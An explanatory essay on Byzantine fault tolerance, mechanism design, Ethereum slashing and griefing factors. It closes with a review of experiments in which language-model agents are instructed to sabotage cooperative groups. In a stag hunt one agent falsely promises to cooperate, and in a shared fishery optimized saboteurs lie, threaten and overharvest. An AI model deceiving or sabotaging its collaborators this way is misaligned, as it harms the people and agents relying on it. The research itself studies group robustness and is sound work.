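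Groups can still agree in practice despite this result, because endless bad luck with timing is unlikely. Fischer and colleagues note that designers can get around the problem by assuming something about timing or by accepting a protocol that finishes with probability 1 instead of with certainty.

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) takes the first approach. In one version of its model, messages may be late or lost at first, but from some unknown moment on, they all arrive within a fixed time. A protocol for this model can guarantee safety however late the messages are, meaning that it never reaches a wrong result, such as two honest participants making different decisions. Once messages are arriving within the fixed time, it can also guarantee liveness, meaning that it eventually reaches a result.

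The table shows how many participants it takes to tolerate f faulty ones, according to Dwork and colleagues.

| What faulty participants may do | Known limit on delays | Limit holds only eventually | No limit on delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Any number can be faulty | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Anything, but messages carry signatures | Any number can be faulty | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Anything, and there are no signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |

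The middle column best describes the internet, and under its assumptions signatures don't reduce the number of participants required. Suppose Ruth wants to attack, Omar wants to retreat, and the third general, Tom, is a traitor. Tom sends Ruth a signed vote to attack and Omar a signed vote to retreat, while the messages between Ruth and Omar are delayed. Ruth can't wait forever, because Omar may have stopped sending messages. Everyone she has heard from wants to attack, so she attacks. Omar has heard only from Tom too, so he retreats. When the delayed messages arrive, the signatures prove that Tom lied, but Ruth and Omar have already acted.

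### The arithmetic of overlapping groups

If f of a group's n participants may never answer, the group must be able to decide with only n − f votes. A quorum is a set of voters large enough to decide.

With four participants and one traitor, a decision needs approval from a quorum of three. Any two quorums share at least two participants, because 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, and at least one of those two is honest. An honest participant doesn't vote for two contradictory decisions, so two such decisions can't both be approved.

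With three participants, a quorum has two members, and two quorums may share just one. Tom was that shared member, which let him lead Ruth and Omar to different decisions.

In general, two quorums of n − f members share at least n − 2f members. This overlap must be larger than f to guarantee that it includes an honest participant, so n must be at least 3f + 1. At that size, a quorum has 2f + 1 members and two quorums share at least f + 1. Four, five or six participants can therefore tolerate one traitor, seven can tolerate two, and ten can tolerate three.

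If participants may stop but never lie, one shared member is enough, so n − 2f ≥ 1 and the requirement falls to 2f + 1 participants. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) describes such a system, which Liskov and Oki developed in the 1980s. They deliberately ignored Byzantine faults, partly because crashes were common then and seemed more urgent.

### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

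Castro and Liskov (1999) extended that design to participants who lie. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* describes how to run a service, such as a file store or a bank's accounts, on 3f + 1 computers called replicas. All replicas start in the same state and respond to a given request in the same way, so they stay identical if they carry out the same requests in the same order. The protocol's main task is to get the replicas to agree on that order.

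One replica, called the primary, proposes the order, and the others are backups. Each request goes through five steps:

1. **Request.** A client sends a signed request to the primary.
2. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the request a number and announces it to the backups.
3. **Prepare.** Each backup tells all the other replicas that it accepts the proposal, unless it has already accepted a different request with that number. The request is prepared at a replica that has the primary's proposal and matching messages from 2f backups, which may include itself.
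4. **Commit.** Replicas at which the request is prepared announce this to the others. A replica that has 2f + 1 matching announcements, including its own, carries out the request after all those with lower numbers.
5. **Reply.** The replicas send the result to the client, who accepts it after receiving the same answer from f + 1 of them, because at least one of those must be honest.

Suppose a bank has four replicas, and the owner of an account containing €100 requests two payments of €100, one to a shop and one to a landlord. Replica 0, the primary, is malicious. It tells replicas 1 and 2 that request number 8 is the payment to the shop, but tells replica 3 that it's the payment to the landlord.

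Replicas 1 and 2 accept the payment to the shop, so it is prepared at both. Replica 3 needs another backup to confirm the payment to the landlord, but replicas 1 and 2 won't, because they have already accepted a different request as number 8. The bank therefore can't pay the same €100 twice.

Replica 0 can still cause a delay. Replicas 1 and 2 need a third commit message, which only replica 0 could send, since the payment to the shop isn't prepared at replica 3. If replica 0 sends nothing, the backups time out and replace it with replica 1 in a step called a view change. The new primary collects reports from three replicas, including itself, about which requests were prepared. Any three of the four include replica 1 or 2, so the reports contain proof that the payment to the shop was prepared as number 8. The new primary has to propose that payment again under the same number, and the backups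 check that it does. The payment to the landlord gets a later number, and every honest replica rejects it because the account is empty.

The commit step protects requests that some replica has already carried out. A replica carries out a request only after receiving 2f + 1 commit messages, at least f + 1 of them from honest replicas that hold proof that the request was prepared. Any 2f + 1 reports collected during a view change include at least one from those honest replicas, so a new primary can't give the request's sequence number to a different request.

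Replicas take turns as primary, so at most f malicious ones can serve in a row. If view changes keep failing, the replicas double their waiting time after each attempt. Clients eventually receive answers unless delays keep growing faster than these waiting times.

Safety doesn't depend on timing. Some earlier systems expelled replicas that seemed to have failed, so an attacker could slow down honest replicas until the others expelled them. Castro and Liskov point out that slowing down a replica is usually easier than taking control of it.

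In their tests, a file service using the protocol was only 3% slower than a standard one without replicas. The tests measured normal operation, and the software didn't yet include view changes, so the figure doesn't show how the service would perform under attack. Liveness is still difficult to achieve. Bravo, Chockler and Gotsman write in *Liveness and latency of Byzantine state-machine replication* (2024) that protocols of this type are central to modern blockchains, and that their designers have often introduced subtle bugs when trying to guarantee liveness.

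### Limiting harm instead of deterring it

Unlike grim trigger, a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol doesn't use threats. It limits the harm that faulty participants can do, whatever they want.

The protocol can also tolerate far more bad participants. In a large anonymous group of a million people, cooperation largely collapses if about 1,000 are expected to always defect. A Byzantine protocol with a million members could in principle tolerate 333,333 traitors, though it would be extremely slow. The difference is mainly that Sugaya and Wolitzky's ordinary players defect when they benefit from it, while loyal generals follow the protocol by definition.

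This approach also assumes a firm upper limit on the number of bad participants instead of treating that number as uncertain. The guarantee can fail completely above that limit. If two of four replicas are traitors, they can form a quorum of three with each honest replica separately and get the two honest replicas to make contradictory decisions.

A later system by Castro and Liskov periodically restores replicas to a healthy state, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. It can therefore survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within the same short period.

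### One attacker with many names

Counting votes is useful only if each participant has one vote. Castro and Liskov's replicas hold one another's public keys and use them to check signatures, so a stranger can't vote. In an open network, an attacker may be able to join many times under different names. Douceur (2002) named this problem in *The Sybil Attack*. If a protocol has 100 honest participants, an attacker needs only 50 false identities to exceed the limit, because a group of 150 can tolerate at most 49 faulty members.

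Without a trusted authority to confirm identities, a group could test newcomers with a task that one computer couldn't do for several identities at once, such as solving a different puzzle for each identity within a minute. Douceur shows that an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 50 participants, and that if the group tests newcomers one at a time, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each test and create as many identities as it likes.

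Letting members vouch for newcomers gives attackers more ways to gain identities. If ten vouchers are enough to admit someone, an attacker with ten accepted identities can use them to admit any number of others. Even an attacker with minimal resources can exploit members who test newcomers at different times. In a group of 100 honest members, the attacker could present a different identity to each of ten sets of ten members, and all ten identities would be accepted. A protocol that tolerates faults in a third of its identities would then tolerate faults in only about a thirtieth of its real participants.

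Douceur concludes that large systems need some central authority to establish participants' identities. This authority may be implicit, as when a system identifies computers by their internet addresses and so relies on the organization that allocates those addresses. A protocol can therefore spread decisions across many participants and still depend on a central authority to control who takes part.

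### Failures with a common cause

Adding replicas makes a system more reliable only if they don't all fail together. Suppose each replica has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. With four replicas, the guarantee no longer holds if two or more are faulty, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,700. With seven, the threshold is three, and the chance is about 1 in 29,000. But if all the replicas run the same program, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it, the chance of failure is at least 1 in 100 however many replicas there are.

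Castro and Liskov therefore recommend giving each replica different software, a different operating system and a different administrator. Separate teams could each write their own version of the program, but a commentary also called *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020) cautions that this is difficult and doesn't always work, because developers tend to make similar mistakes in similar places. *BASE* describes a cheaper approach that lets each replica run a different existing file system. The replicated service performed about as well as the file systems it used.

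### What agreement leaves out

Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they left "bad plan" undefined because it is hard to formalize. They argue that a majority vote gives enough protection. A few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and in that case neither choice could be called bad.

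Suppose seven generals vote and two are traitors. The loyal generals favor attack by three to two, but both traitors vote to retreat, so retreat wins by four to three. The loss may be small if the loyal generals share a goal and are equally well informed, but a narrow majority of them could lose a great deal if the vote is about who should pay for something.

Agreement can't correct bad information either. A broken sensor may send the same false reading to every processor, and the protocol guarantees only that they all use it. A client can also write meaningless data to a shared file, and every honest replica will store it. Castro and Liskov reduce this danger by controlling what each client may change. They also note that a faulty replica can still leak private information.

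The protocol doesn't ensure fair treatment. If two customers want the last concert ticket, a malicious primary can put its friend's request first, and all the honest replicas will agree on that order. The primary can also slow the service down by answering just before the backups' timers run out. Outcomes covered by the folk theorem give each player more than the minmax payoff, but Byzantine agreement doesn't guarantee anything about payoffs.

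Following the protocol uses computing time, storage and network traffic, and the protocol doesn't pay the replicas' owners for them. If an owner saves money by having a replica skip its checks, that replica counts as faulty even if the owner means no harm. If a third or more of the replicas skip their checks, the guarantee no longer applies.

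## Can one protocol withstand self-interested and malicious participants at once?

Most people who run a replica want the service to work, but they might not follow its protocol faithfully if deviating saves them time or electricity. Byzantine protocols don't account for this self-interest, and most game theory leaves out malicious participants.

Suppose seven replicas vote on batches of payments, and a batch needs five votes to pass. Two replicas are malicious. The other five belong to self-interested owners, who each pay 1 cent to check a batch and lose €1 if an invalid one passes. If all five check, an invalid batch gets two votes. If one owner stops checking and approves everything, it gets three votes and still fails, so that owner saves a cent and loses nothing. But the other owners can reason the same way, and once three of them stop checking, the malicious replicas can pass any batch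 they like.

The protocol's safety margin makes any single check unnecessary, so it is not a Nash equilibrium for every owner to check. It is an equilibrium for none of them to check, since a lone checker can't stop a batch that everyone else approves. If invalid batches are common enough, there is also an equilibrium in which exactly three owners check, but those three must know how many replicas are malicious and who else is checking.

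### Fault-tolerant implementation

In *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, Eliaz (2002) considers a planner who wants to choose an outcome that suits people's preferences. The people know one another's preferences, but the planner doesn't. Up to k of the n people are "faulty" and may do anything. Eliaz mostly treats them as people who make mistakes, but notes that they could also be malicious agents who want the planner to fail.

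The planner's scheme has to meet two conditions. First, with up to k faulty players, following the plan must be each ordinary player's best choice as long as the other ordinary players follow it, whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do. Eliaz calls this a k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium. Second, the outcome must still be right despite what the faulty players do. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction meets the first condition but not the second, because one reckless or spiteful bidder can outbid the person who values the object most.

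One of Eliaz's mechanisms meets both. Suppose seven people apply for an apartment, and up to two are faulty. Each ordinary applicant would most like to have it, would next prefer that it go to the neediest person, and would rather leave it empty than see anyone else get it. They all know that the neediest is Ada. Each applicant names someone, and the planner applies these rules:

- If at least five people name the same person, that person gets the apartment.
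- If exactly four do, that person still gets it, unless the other three all name the same alternative, who must not be one of those three.
- Otherwise the planner usually keeps the apartment.

If the five ordinary applicants name Ada, two malicious ones can't change the result. Ben, an ordinary applicant, could join them, but the three of them can't give the apartment to Ben, and he prefers Ada to anyone else they could choose.

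The second rule also lets a minority correct a mistake. If everyone named Carl, an ordinary player who thought two faulty players might switch to Ada would want to join them, so everyone naming Carl is not a fault-tolerant equilibrium. It is still an ordinary Nash equilibrium if nobody expects faulty players to switch. Eliaz argues that players are unlikely to settle on it, because they would have to predict one another's beliefs about the faulty players.

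Mechanisms of this kind work for a broad class of goals when there are at least three players and k is less than n/2 − 1. A group of 100 can therefore include 48 faulty players, compared with 33 in Byzantine agreement without signatures. The limit is higher because the planner collects everyone's answers, so a faulty player can't tell different people different things. However, a mechanism built for k faulty players may not work if the players know that fewer than k are faulty.

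The first condition is hard to meet when following the plan takes effort. If Ruth knew that Tom was malicious and ignored her messages, she would save effort by not writing to him, so writing is not always her best choice. The apartment example avoids this difficulty because naming someone takes no effort.

### Protection against coalitions

Eliaz considers self-interested players who depart from the plan one at a time, but several might gain by doing so together. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern (2006) addressed this in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*. They call a plan (k,t)-robust if it meets two conditions:

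- **Immunity:** whatever up to t players do, none of the others ends up worse off than if everyone had followed the plan.
- **Resilience:** no coalition of up to k players can gain by departing from the plan, even if up to t others are misbehaving at the same time.

A plan can be resilient without being immune. Suppose ten people are negotiating. If all of them stay at the table, each gets 2 points. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 point each and those who stay get nothing. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, so the plan to stay is fully resilient. But it has no immunity, because if just one person leaves, the other nine lose 2 points each.

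Abraham and colleagues asked when a group could do without a trusted mediator. A mediator makes the generals' problem easy, because the commander gives the mediator an order and the mediator passes the same order to everyone. Halpern's slides, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, list how large a group must be for its members to replace the mediator by talking among themselves. The last column gives the minimum size when coalitions have two members and two members of the group are malicious.

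| What the group can rely on | Members needed | Example (k = 2, t = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of members' payoffs | More than 3k + 3t | 13 |
| Known payoffs and a way to punish cheats | More than 2k + 3t | 11 |
| A way to broadcast to everyone at once (approximate result) | More than 2k + 2t | 9 |
| Cryptography, limits on computing power and a way to punish cheats (approximate result) | More than k + t | 5 |

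Without coalitions (k = 0), the first row gives the usual Byzantine requirement of 3t + 1. In that row, each colluding self-interested member raises the required size as much as a malicious one does. This is probably because a protocol designed without knowledge of members' payoffs can't use those payoffs to restrain anyone.

*Fault tolerance in large games* shows that certain large games tolerate some irrational or colluding players without any special design. When each player has little effect on the others' payoffs, one bad player can do little harm. In a repeated game, however, a defector is harder to detect among many players, so a few constant defectors can end cooperation in a large anonymous group.

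### A backup service that makes compliance pay

Aiyer and colleagues built a working service for groups with both self-interested and malicious members. Their BAR model divides participants into Byzantine, altruistic and rational, where altruistic members follow the protocol even when it is against their interests. They assumed that at most (n − 2)/3 members are Byzantine and that all the others are self-interested, so the service works without any altruists.

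The service, BAR-B, lets people such as coworkers or students in a dormitory store encrypted backups on one another's computers. In a ten-member group that can survive two faults, a member provides about 1.3 GB of space for each gigabyte they back up. The obvious way to cheat is to accept other people's data and then delete it.

To prevent this, members sign a receipt for everything they store. When the owner asks, the storer must return the data or prove that it no longer has to, for example because the storage period has expired. Any other signed answer is proof of misbehavior, and the other members expel the storer.

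Silence is harder to punish, because the storer can claim that the request never arrived. BAR-B therefore has a "witness", a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol that the members run together. If a request goes through the witness and the storer doesn't answer in time, the group can certify the failure. Owners normally contact storers directly and send the witness only a summary of the request. Storers have a reason to answer, because handling the full request through the witness would use more of their resources.

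Members also need a reason to do the work of running the witness. Aiyer and colleagues changed Castro and Liskov's protocol in several ways to provide one:

- **Withholding replies:** if a member fails to send an expected message, its partner stops communicating with it until it does. In a group of eleven with up to three Byzantine members, a member needs answers from seven of the other ten to get its own requests through. Three may never answer, so offending even one more could lock it out.
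- **Balancing costs:** a member might falsely report that a long message never arrived, to avoid passing it on. The protocol makes this report at least as long as the longest possible message, so the lie saves nothing.
- **Penance:** members whose timeout messages come too early or too late must send extra messages to the others. The member who reports them doesn't have to receive these messages, so honest reporting adds no work.
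- **Taking turns:** each member regularly gets to propose a request, but can't help decide whether its own proposal has timed out. Excluding the proposer raises the minimum group size from 3f + 1 to 3f + 2.

Aiyer and colleagues prove that no single member gains by leaving out, changing, delaying or adding a message. Their proof assumes that members value the service far more than the burden it places on them and expect Byzantine members to behave as harmfully as possible. This is less demanding than Eliaz's condition because compliance has to be best only against the most harmful behavior, not every possible behavior. But a member who expected milder faults might risk skipping a message.

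The tests mainly measured speed. Eleven computers took 219 seconds to store 100 MB and 90 seconds to retrieve it. Agreement among five computers took just under 60 milliseconds, compared with 15 milliseconds for Castro and Liskov's protocol on slower machines, largely because BAR-B needs digital signatures. In another test, taking turns as leader limited the delay a deliberately slow leader could cause. None of the tests involved real users with a reason to cheat, so the evidence that people would comply comes from the proof and its assumptions.

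### Deposits on a blockchain

Expulsion from BAR-B punishes only people who want backups, and a trusted authority decides who can join. Ethereum, a public ledger that anyone can help maintain, uses deposits instead. Its validators deposit ether (ETH), the network's currency, and vote on which blocks of transactions to add. Their voting power depends on how much they deposit, so an attacker gains no extra voting power by splitting a deposit among false identities.

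A block becomes final when validators with two-thirds of all deposits vote for it. If two contradictory blocks become final, validators with at least a third of the deposits must have voted for both, and their signatures prove it. Ethereum then "slashes" them, destroying some or all of their deposits and removing them from the network.

According to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a validator with 32 ETH immediately loses about 0.008 ETH, or 1/4,096 of its deposit, and begins a 36-day removal period. On day 18 it pays a second penalty, which depends on how many others Ethereum has slashed at around the same time. eth2book.info's *Slashing*, a chapter of a technical guide, gives the formula:

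second penalty = the smaller of B and 3 × B × S/T.

Here B is the validator's deposit, S is the total deposits of validators slashed in the 18 days before and after, and T is the total of active deposits.

| Share of all deposits slashed in the period | Second penalty on a 32 ETH deposit |
|---|---|
| One isolated validator | Almost nothing |
| 1% | About 1 ETH |
| 5% | 4.8 ETH |
| 20% | 19.2 ETH |
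| One-third or more | 32 ETH |

Slashed validators also pay about 0.05 ETH for votes they miss during the removal period, according to Figment's *Beyond the Basics*. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports that Ethereum's next upgrade still had no mainnet launch date in late November 2026.

Slashing has mostly punished accidents so far. According to eth2book.info, nearly every case appears to have involved an operator running the same validator on two machines. One exception was a deliberate attack on a service that passes blocks between participants.

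### What a deposit means to a spiteful attacker

The griefing factor is the damage an attacker does to others divided by the attacker's own loss. George (2023), in *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, gives an example in which Alice can give up $1 to stop Bob from receiving $2, so her griefing factor is 2. A spiteful player attacks when their spite weight α is greater than 1 divided by the griefing factor, so Alice would attack if her α were above 0.5. In the ten-person negotiation, someone who walks out loses 1 point and makes the others lose 18 in total, so an α above 0.06 is enough if they care about the others' total loss.

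Suppose an attack earns the attacker €50 and does €500 of harm to others, but the attacker forfeits a €100 deposit. The deposit deters a profit-seeker, who would lose €50 overall. A spiteful attacker pays the same €50 to do €500 of harm, a griefing factor of 10, and goes ahead if α is above 0.1. With a €300 deposit, the net cost rises to €250, and the attacker goes ahead only if α is above 0.5.

A purely malicious attacker will pay either price, but can afford fewer attacks at the higher one. With €3,000 to lose, it can attack 60 times at a net cost of €50 each and do €30,000 of harm. At €250 each, it can attack only 12 times and do €6,000 of harm. In general, the total harm is at most the attacker's budget multiplied by the griefing factor. So a designer who can't deter malice can still limit the damage by keeping the griefing factor low. In *The Triangle of Harm*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin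 (2019) describes such a limit as a central aim of the network's penalties.

The lowest possible griefing factor depends on whether the system can identify who is at fault. For each vote included in a block, Ethereum pays the block's proposer about one-seventh of what it pays the voter. A proposer who leaves out a vote can cost the voter part of their reward while losing only about a seventh as much, which is a griefing factor of about 7. A voter can also harm the proposer by voting late, with a griefing factor of about 1/7.

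The ledger looks the same whichever side is at fault, so Ethereum can't punish only the guilty one. George points out that the two griefing factors are reciprocals, so at least one must be 1 or more. Making one kind of harm more expensive for the attacker makes the other kind cheaper. Buterin's answer is to penalize both sides, but either side can then hurt the other by accepting a penalty itself.

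Some attacks that look spiteful may be profitable in the long run. *Discouragement Attacks* describes how an attacker can drive other validators out by reducing their earnings. Ethereum pays each validator more when there are fewer of them, so those who stay, including the attacker, earn more. In one version of the model, each remaining validator gains half of what each victim originally lost. The attacker therefore profits eventually if it loses less than half as much per validator as its victims do.

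### Penalties that grow with the number of offenders

A fixed penalty high enough to deter a major attack could ruin someone who makes an honest mistake. Ethereum's second penalty avoids this without judging motives, by taking a larger share of each offender's deposit when more deposits are involved at once. Mistakes usually happen separately, while finalizing contradictory blocks requires a third of all deposits at once. The Ethereum researcher mikeneuder explains that the penalties are meant to take everything from validators who join an attack of that size. A group's total loss grows with the square of its size. A group with 1% of all deposits loses 3% of its money, while a group with 10% loses 30%, which is a hundred times as much in total.

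This rule also makes each validator's penalty depend on what others do, which a malicious validator could exploit. Suppose an operator with 4% of all deposits is accidentally slashed, and a malicious validator with 1% deliberately gets itself slashed in the same period. The operator's penalty rises from 12% to 15% of its deposit, an extra loss of 0.12% of all deposits. The attacker loses 15% of its own deposit, or 0.15% of all deposits, so its griefing factor is 0.8. For an operator with share m and an attacker with share s, the factor is m/(m + s). This is always below 1, so the attacker loses more than the extra loss it causes, which would deter most spiteful validators.

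Operators who all use the same software are likely to fail together, so the rule gives them a reason to use different programs. *EIP-7716* (dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar rule for validators that go offline, with higher penalties when unusually many are offline at once.

Ethereum also penalizes validators who stop voting. If the network goes more than four voting periods, or about 26 minutes, without finalizing a block, it gradually reduces the deposits of inactive validators until they hold less than a third of the total. The others can then finalize blocks again. Malicious validators can therefore stop the ledger only temporarily, and they lose part of their deposits if they do.

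But this solution relies on a timing assumption that Castro and Liskov avoided. If a network failure split the validators into two groups, each group would see the other as inactive. If the split lasted long enough, the two groups could finalize conflicting blocks.

### Bribery and collusion

In the BAR model, members who collude count as Byzantine. This works only if few members collude, but a malicious attacker may be able to recruit others. In the group of seven replicas, the attacker already has two votes and needs three more. A bribe of a few cents might be enough, because an owner who thinks that one vote won't change the result has little reason to refuse. If each owner lost a €1,000 deposit for approving an invalid batch, the attacker would have to pay at least €3,000 for the three votes.

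An attacker can sometimes bribe voters without paying anything. Suppose voters receive €1 if they vote with the majority and nothing otherwise. The attacker promises €1.10 to anyone who votes for the wrong answer, payable only if that answer loses.

| | Wrong answer loses | Wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the right answer | €1 | €0 |
| Vote for the wrong answer | €1.10 | €1 |

Buterin described the "P + epsilon attack" in 2015. In a vote that rewards people for siding with the majority, an attacker promises those who vote for the wrong answer slightly more than the usual reward if that answer loses. Voting for the wrong answer then pays more whatever the others do. If everyone does it, the wrong answer wins and the attacker owes nothing. Voters have to believe the promise, but the attacker can lock the money in a program that pays automatically.

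Slashing makes this attack expensive when there is proof of the offense. Voters who sign two contradictory votes can lose their deposits even if the attack succeeds, so the attacker has to compensate them either way. But slashing can't help against offenses that leave no proof, such as omitting a vote and claiming it arrived late.

A (k,t)-robust plan protects against malicious players who help a self-interested coalition, as long as the coalition has at most k members and there are at most t malicious players. But this protection assumes that the players' payoffs are fixed. If a bribe from outside the game changes them, following the plan may no longer be in the players' interest.

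Attackers can also profit outside the system. Someone who has bet €150 million on a fall in a currency's value might accept losing a €100 million deposit to cause one. George cites Ford and Böhme (2019), who argue that open systems designed to resist profit-seeking attackers must therefore resist Byzantine ones. George thinks weaker protection can be enough if griefing factors are low and designers can estimate the most an attacker could gain outside the system. For example, if nobody would earn more than 20 cents for each euro of harm, no attack with a griefing factor below 5 would be profitable. The maximum outside gain may be hard to estimate for a large public blockchain.

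Eliaz, Abraham and colleagues, and Aiyer and colleagues all set a fixed limit on the number of malicious or faulty members. If members can be bribed, the number of malicious members depends on how much an attacker will pay.

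## What happens when malicious AI agents join cooperative ones?

AI agents built on language models may not follow rules exactly, as Byzantine protocols assume honest participants do, or work out which action benefits them most, as game theory assumes self-interested participants do. Each agent receives its instructions and the other agents' messages as text, and writes its next move in reply. Its output is partly random, so an agent told to cooperate may still misjudge the situation or lose track of the task. Since 2025, researchers have tested how groups of these agents cope when some members are told to cause trouble.

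### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave such groups a simple task. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the honest agents must all settle on one of these starting numbers. None has any reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent sends the others a number and a short argument for it, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, and it counts as a failure if they haven't done so after 50 rounds. When every agent is honest, an ordinary program could solve this after one exchange of messages, for example by adopting the lowest number it has seen.

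The agents ran on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Without malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with Qwen3-8B. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of sixteen in 33.3%.

Some of these groups were warned that the network might contain malicious agents, although it never did. With the larger model, 59.1% of the warned groups reached agreement, compared with 75.4% of the others, which also took about half as long. Suspicion did damage even though no agents were malicious, as it can when people strike first out of fear. But the other groups were told that every agent was honest, so reassurance may account for part of the gap.

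Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones running on the larger model. Even one made agreement much rarer. Most of the failures were deadlocks in which time ran out, which is called a loss of liveness in Byzantine protocols. The groups hardly ever settled on a wrong number, so they mostly kept safety. The attackers were fairly weak, though, because they had to send everyone the same message, unlike the traitors in the generals' problem.

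The rules of the game probably made deadlock more likely. With eight honest agents and four malicious ones, stopping takes eight votes out of twelve, so a single hesitant honest agent can keep the game going. One line in the honest agents' instructions also required all agents to propose the same value to win, and an agent that took this literally would wait forever for the malicious agents to agree.

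### Do stronger models do better?

Berdoz and colleagues tested one adversarial strategy and two models from the same family, both far weaker than the best models of 2026. Other experiments suggest that stronger models coordinate better, but not reliably.

Several of these experiments use the dining philosophers problem, a classic puzzle about shared resources. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, each holds one fork and nobody can eat, which is called deadlock. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B agents deadlocked in 87% to 90% of games, while four commercial models stayed below 54%.

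In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) found higher deadlock rates for some well-known models. When all five agents moved at once and couldn't talk, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of games, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13%, although they ate fewer meals than the GPT, Claude and Grok agents. Each figure comes from just 20 or 30 games, so the order of the models is uncertain.

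Changing the rules made more difference than changing the model. Three rounds of discussion before each move cut Gemini's deadlocks from 90% to zero, while a single round hardly helped. Instructing every second agent to reach for the right fork first, and the others for the left, also cut deadlocks to zero. Both changes let identical agents act differently from one another.

Larger groups and conflicting interests make agreement harder. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) discusses De Marzo, Castellano and García's finding that more capable models can reach consensus in larger groups. But in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), groups of 36 agents with competing incentives reached consensus in only 165 of 2,160 games, and model size seemed to matter little.

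Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested agents that had to make decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agents, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest reports. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the weaker Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

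Being good at a task doesn't by itself protect a model from bad advice. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested leading models with an adviser who was sometimes malicious. Malicious advice significantly reduced their performance, and the models that did best without advice were not reliably the best at resisting bad advice. Ignoring all advice would have meant losing the benefit of good advice, which raised the average success rate to 91%.

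### A false promise in a stag hunt

In both of Berdoz and colleagues' conditions, honest agents lost nothing by continuing to cooperate with a saboteur. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used a game in which misplaced trust lowers an agent's score. Four agents each choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. If all four choose the stag, each gets 10 points. An agent who chooses the hare gets 3 whatever the others do, and one who chooses the stag gets nothing if anyone else chooses the hare. Before choosing, each agent announces one word to the others.

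One agent always announced "stag" and then hunted the hare. This hurts the saboteur more than ordinary cheating would. It gives up the 7 extra points it could have earned by keeping its word, and each of the other three agents loses at least 7. Its griefing factor, the others' total loss divided by its own, is therefore at least 3.

Without a saboteur, all four agents chose the stag in 77% of rounds. With one, this could not happen, because the saboteur did not choose the stag. The share of honest agents choosing the stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second. Over all five rounds, they still chose it half the time, although they could see that one player kept breaking its word.

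The models responded differently to betrayal. Mixtral and DeepSeek agents usually switched to the hare for good after the first betrayal and averaged 2.42 points a round. This is almost exactly the 2.4 that grim trigger would average by earning nothing in one round and 3 points in each of the next four. Qwen and Llama agents kept trying to cooperate and averaged 0.45. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched permanently in all 17 of its four-player games but in only 8 of its 14 six-player games, so a model's behavior can depend on the setting.

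El Mir and colleagues also ran the game without a saboteur but let each agent see only its two neighbors' announcements. All four agents chose the stag in 5% of rounds when the instructions mentioned this limit, and in 100% when they didn't. The instructions that didn't mention the limit also left out the number of players, so the agents may not have realized they were missing anyone's message. Here too, cooperation collapsed when agents had reason to be unsure about the others, even though none of them was malicious.

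### One saboteur in a shared fishery

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) put a saboteur into groups of four that shared a resource. In the main example, agents discussed how many fish each should catch, decided how many to take, and lost the fishery if they took too many. Each game lasted up to 12 rounds. The saboteur followed one of six strategies, including greed, lying, threats and panic buying. Another program wrote the saboteur's plan in advance, chose the version that seemed most persuasive and hardest to detect, and revised it after every round.

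| Model | Rounds the resource lasted, all cooperative | Rounds it lasted with one saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The average GPT-5-mini agent collected 120 units in a cooperative group and 55 in a group with a saboteur. Saboteurs who were greedy or rushed to take fish before the others destroyed the resource fastest, while liars took longer. A saboteur who punished others did the least damage, because it acted only when someone else had taken too much.

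Reciprocity is a poor defense here for the same reason as in the public goods game. The other three agents could only talk and decide how much to take. If they took less, they left more for the saboteur, and if they took more in retaliation, they emptied the fishery themselves. The experiment therefore shows how much harm one member can do when the group can't fine or exclude it.

### Discarding the extreme values

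If agents only need to agree on a number, they can limit a saboteur's influence without knowing which agent it is. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, used a filter from 1980s distributed computing research. If up to B agents may be malicious, each honest agent ignores the B highest and B lowest numbers it receives.

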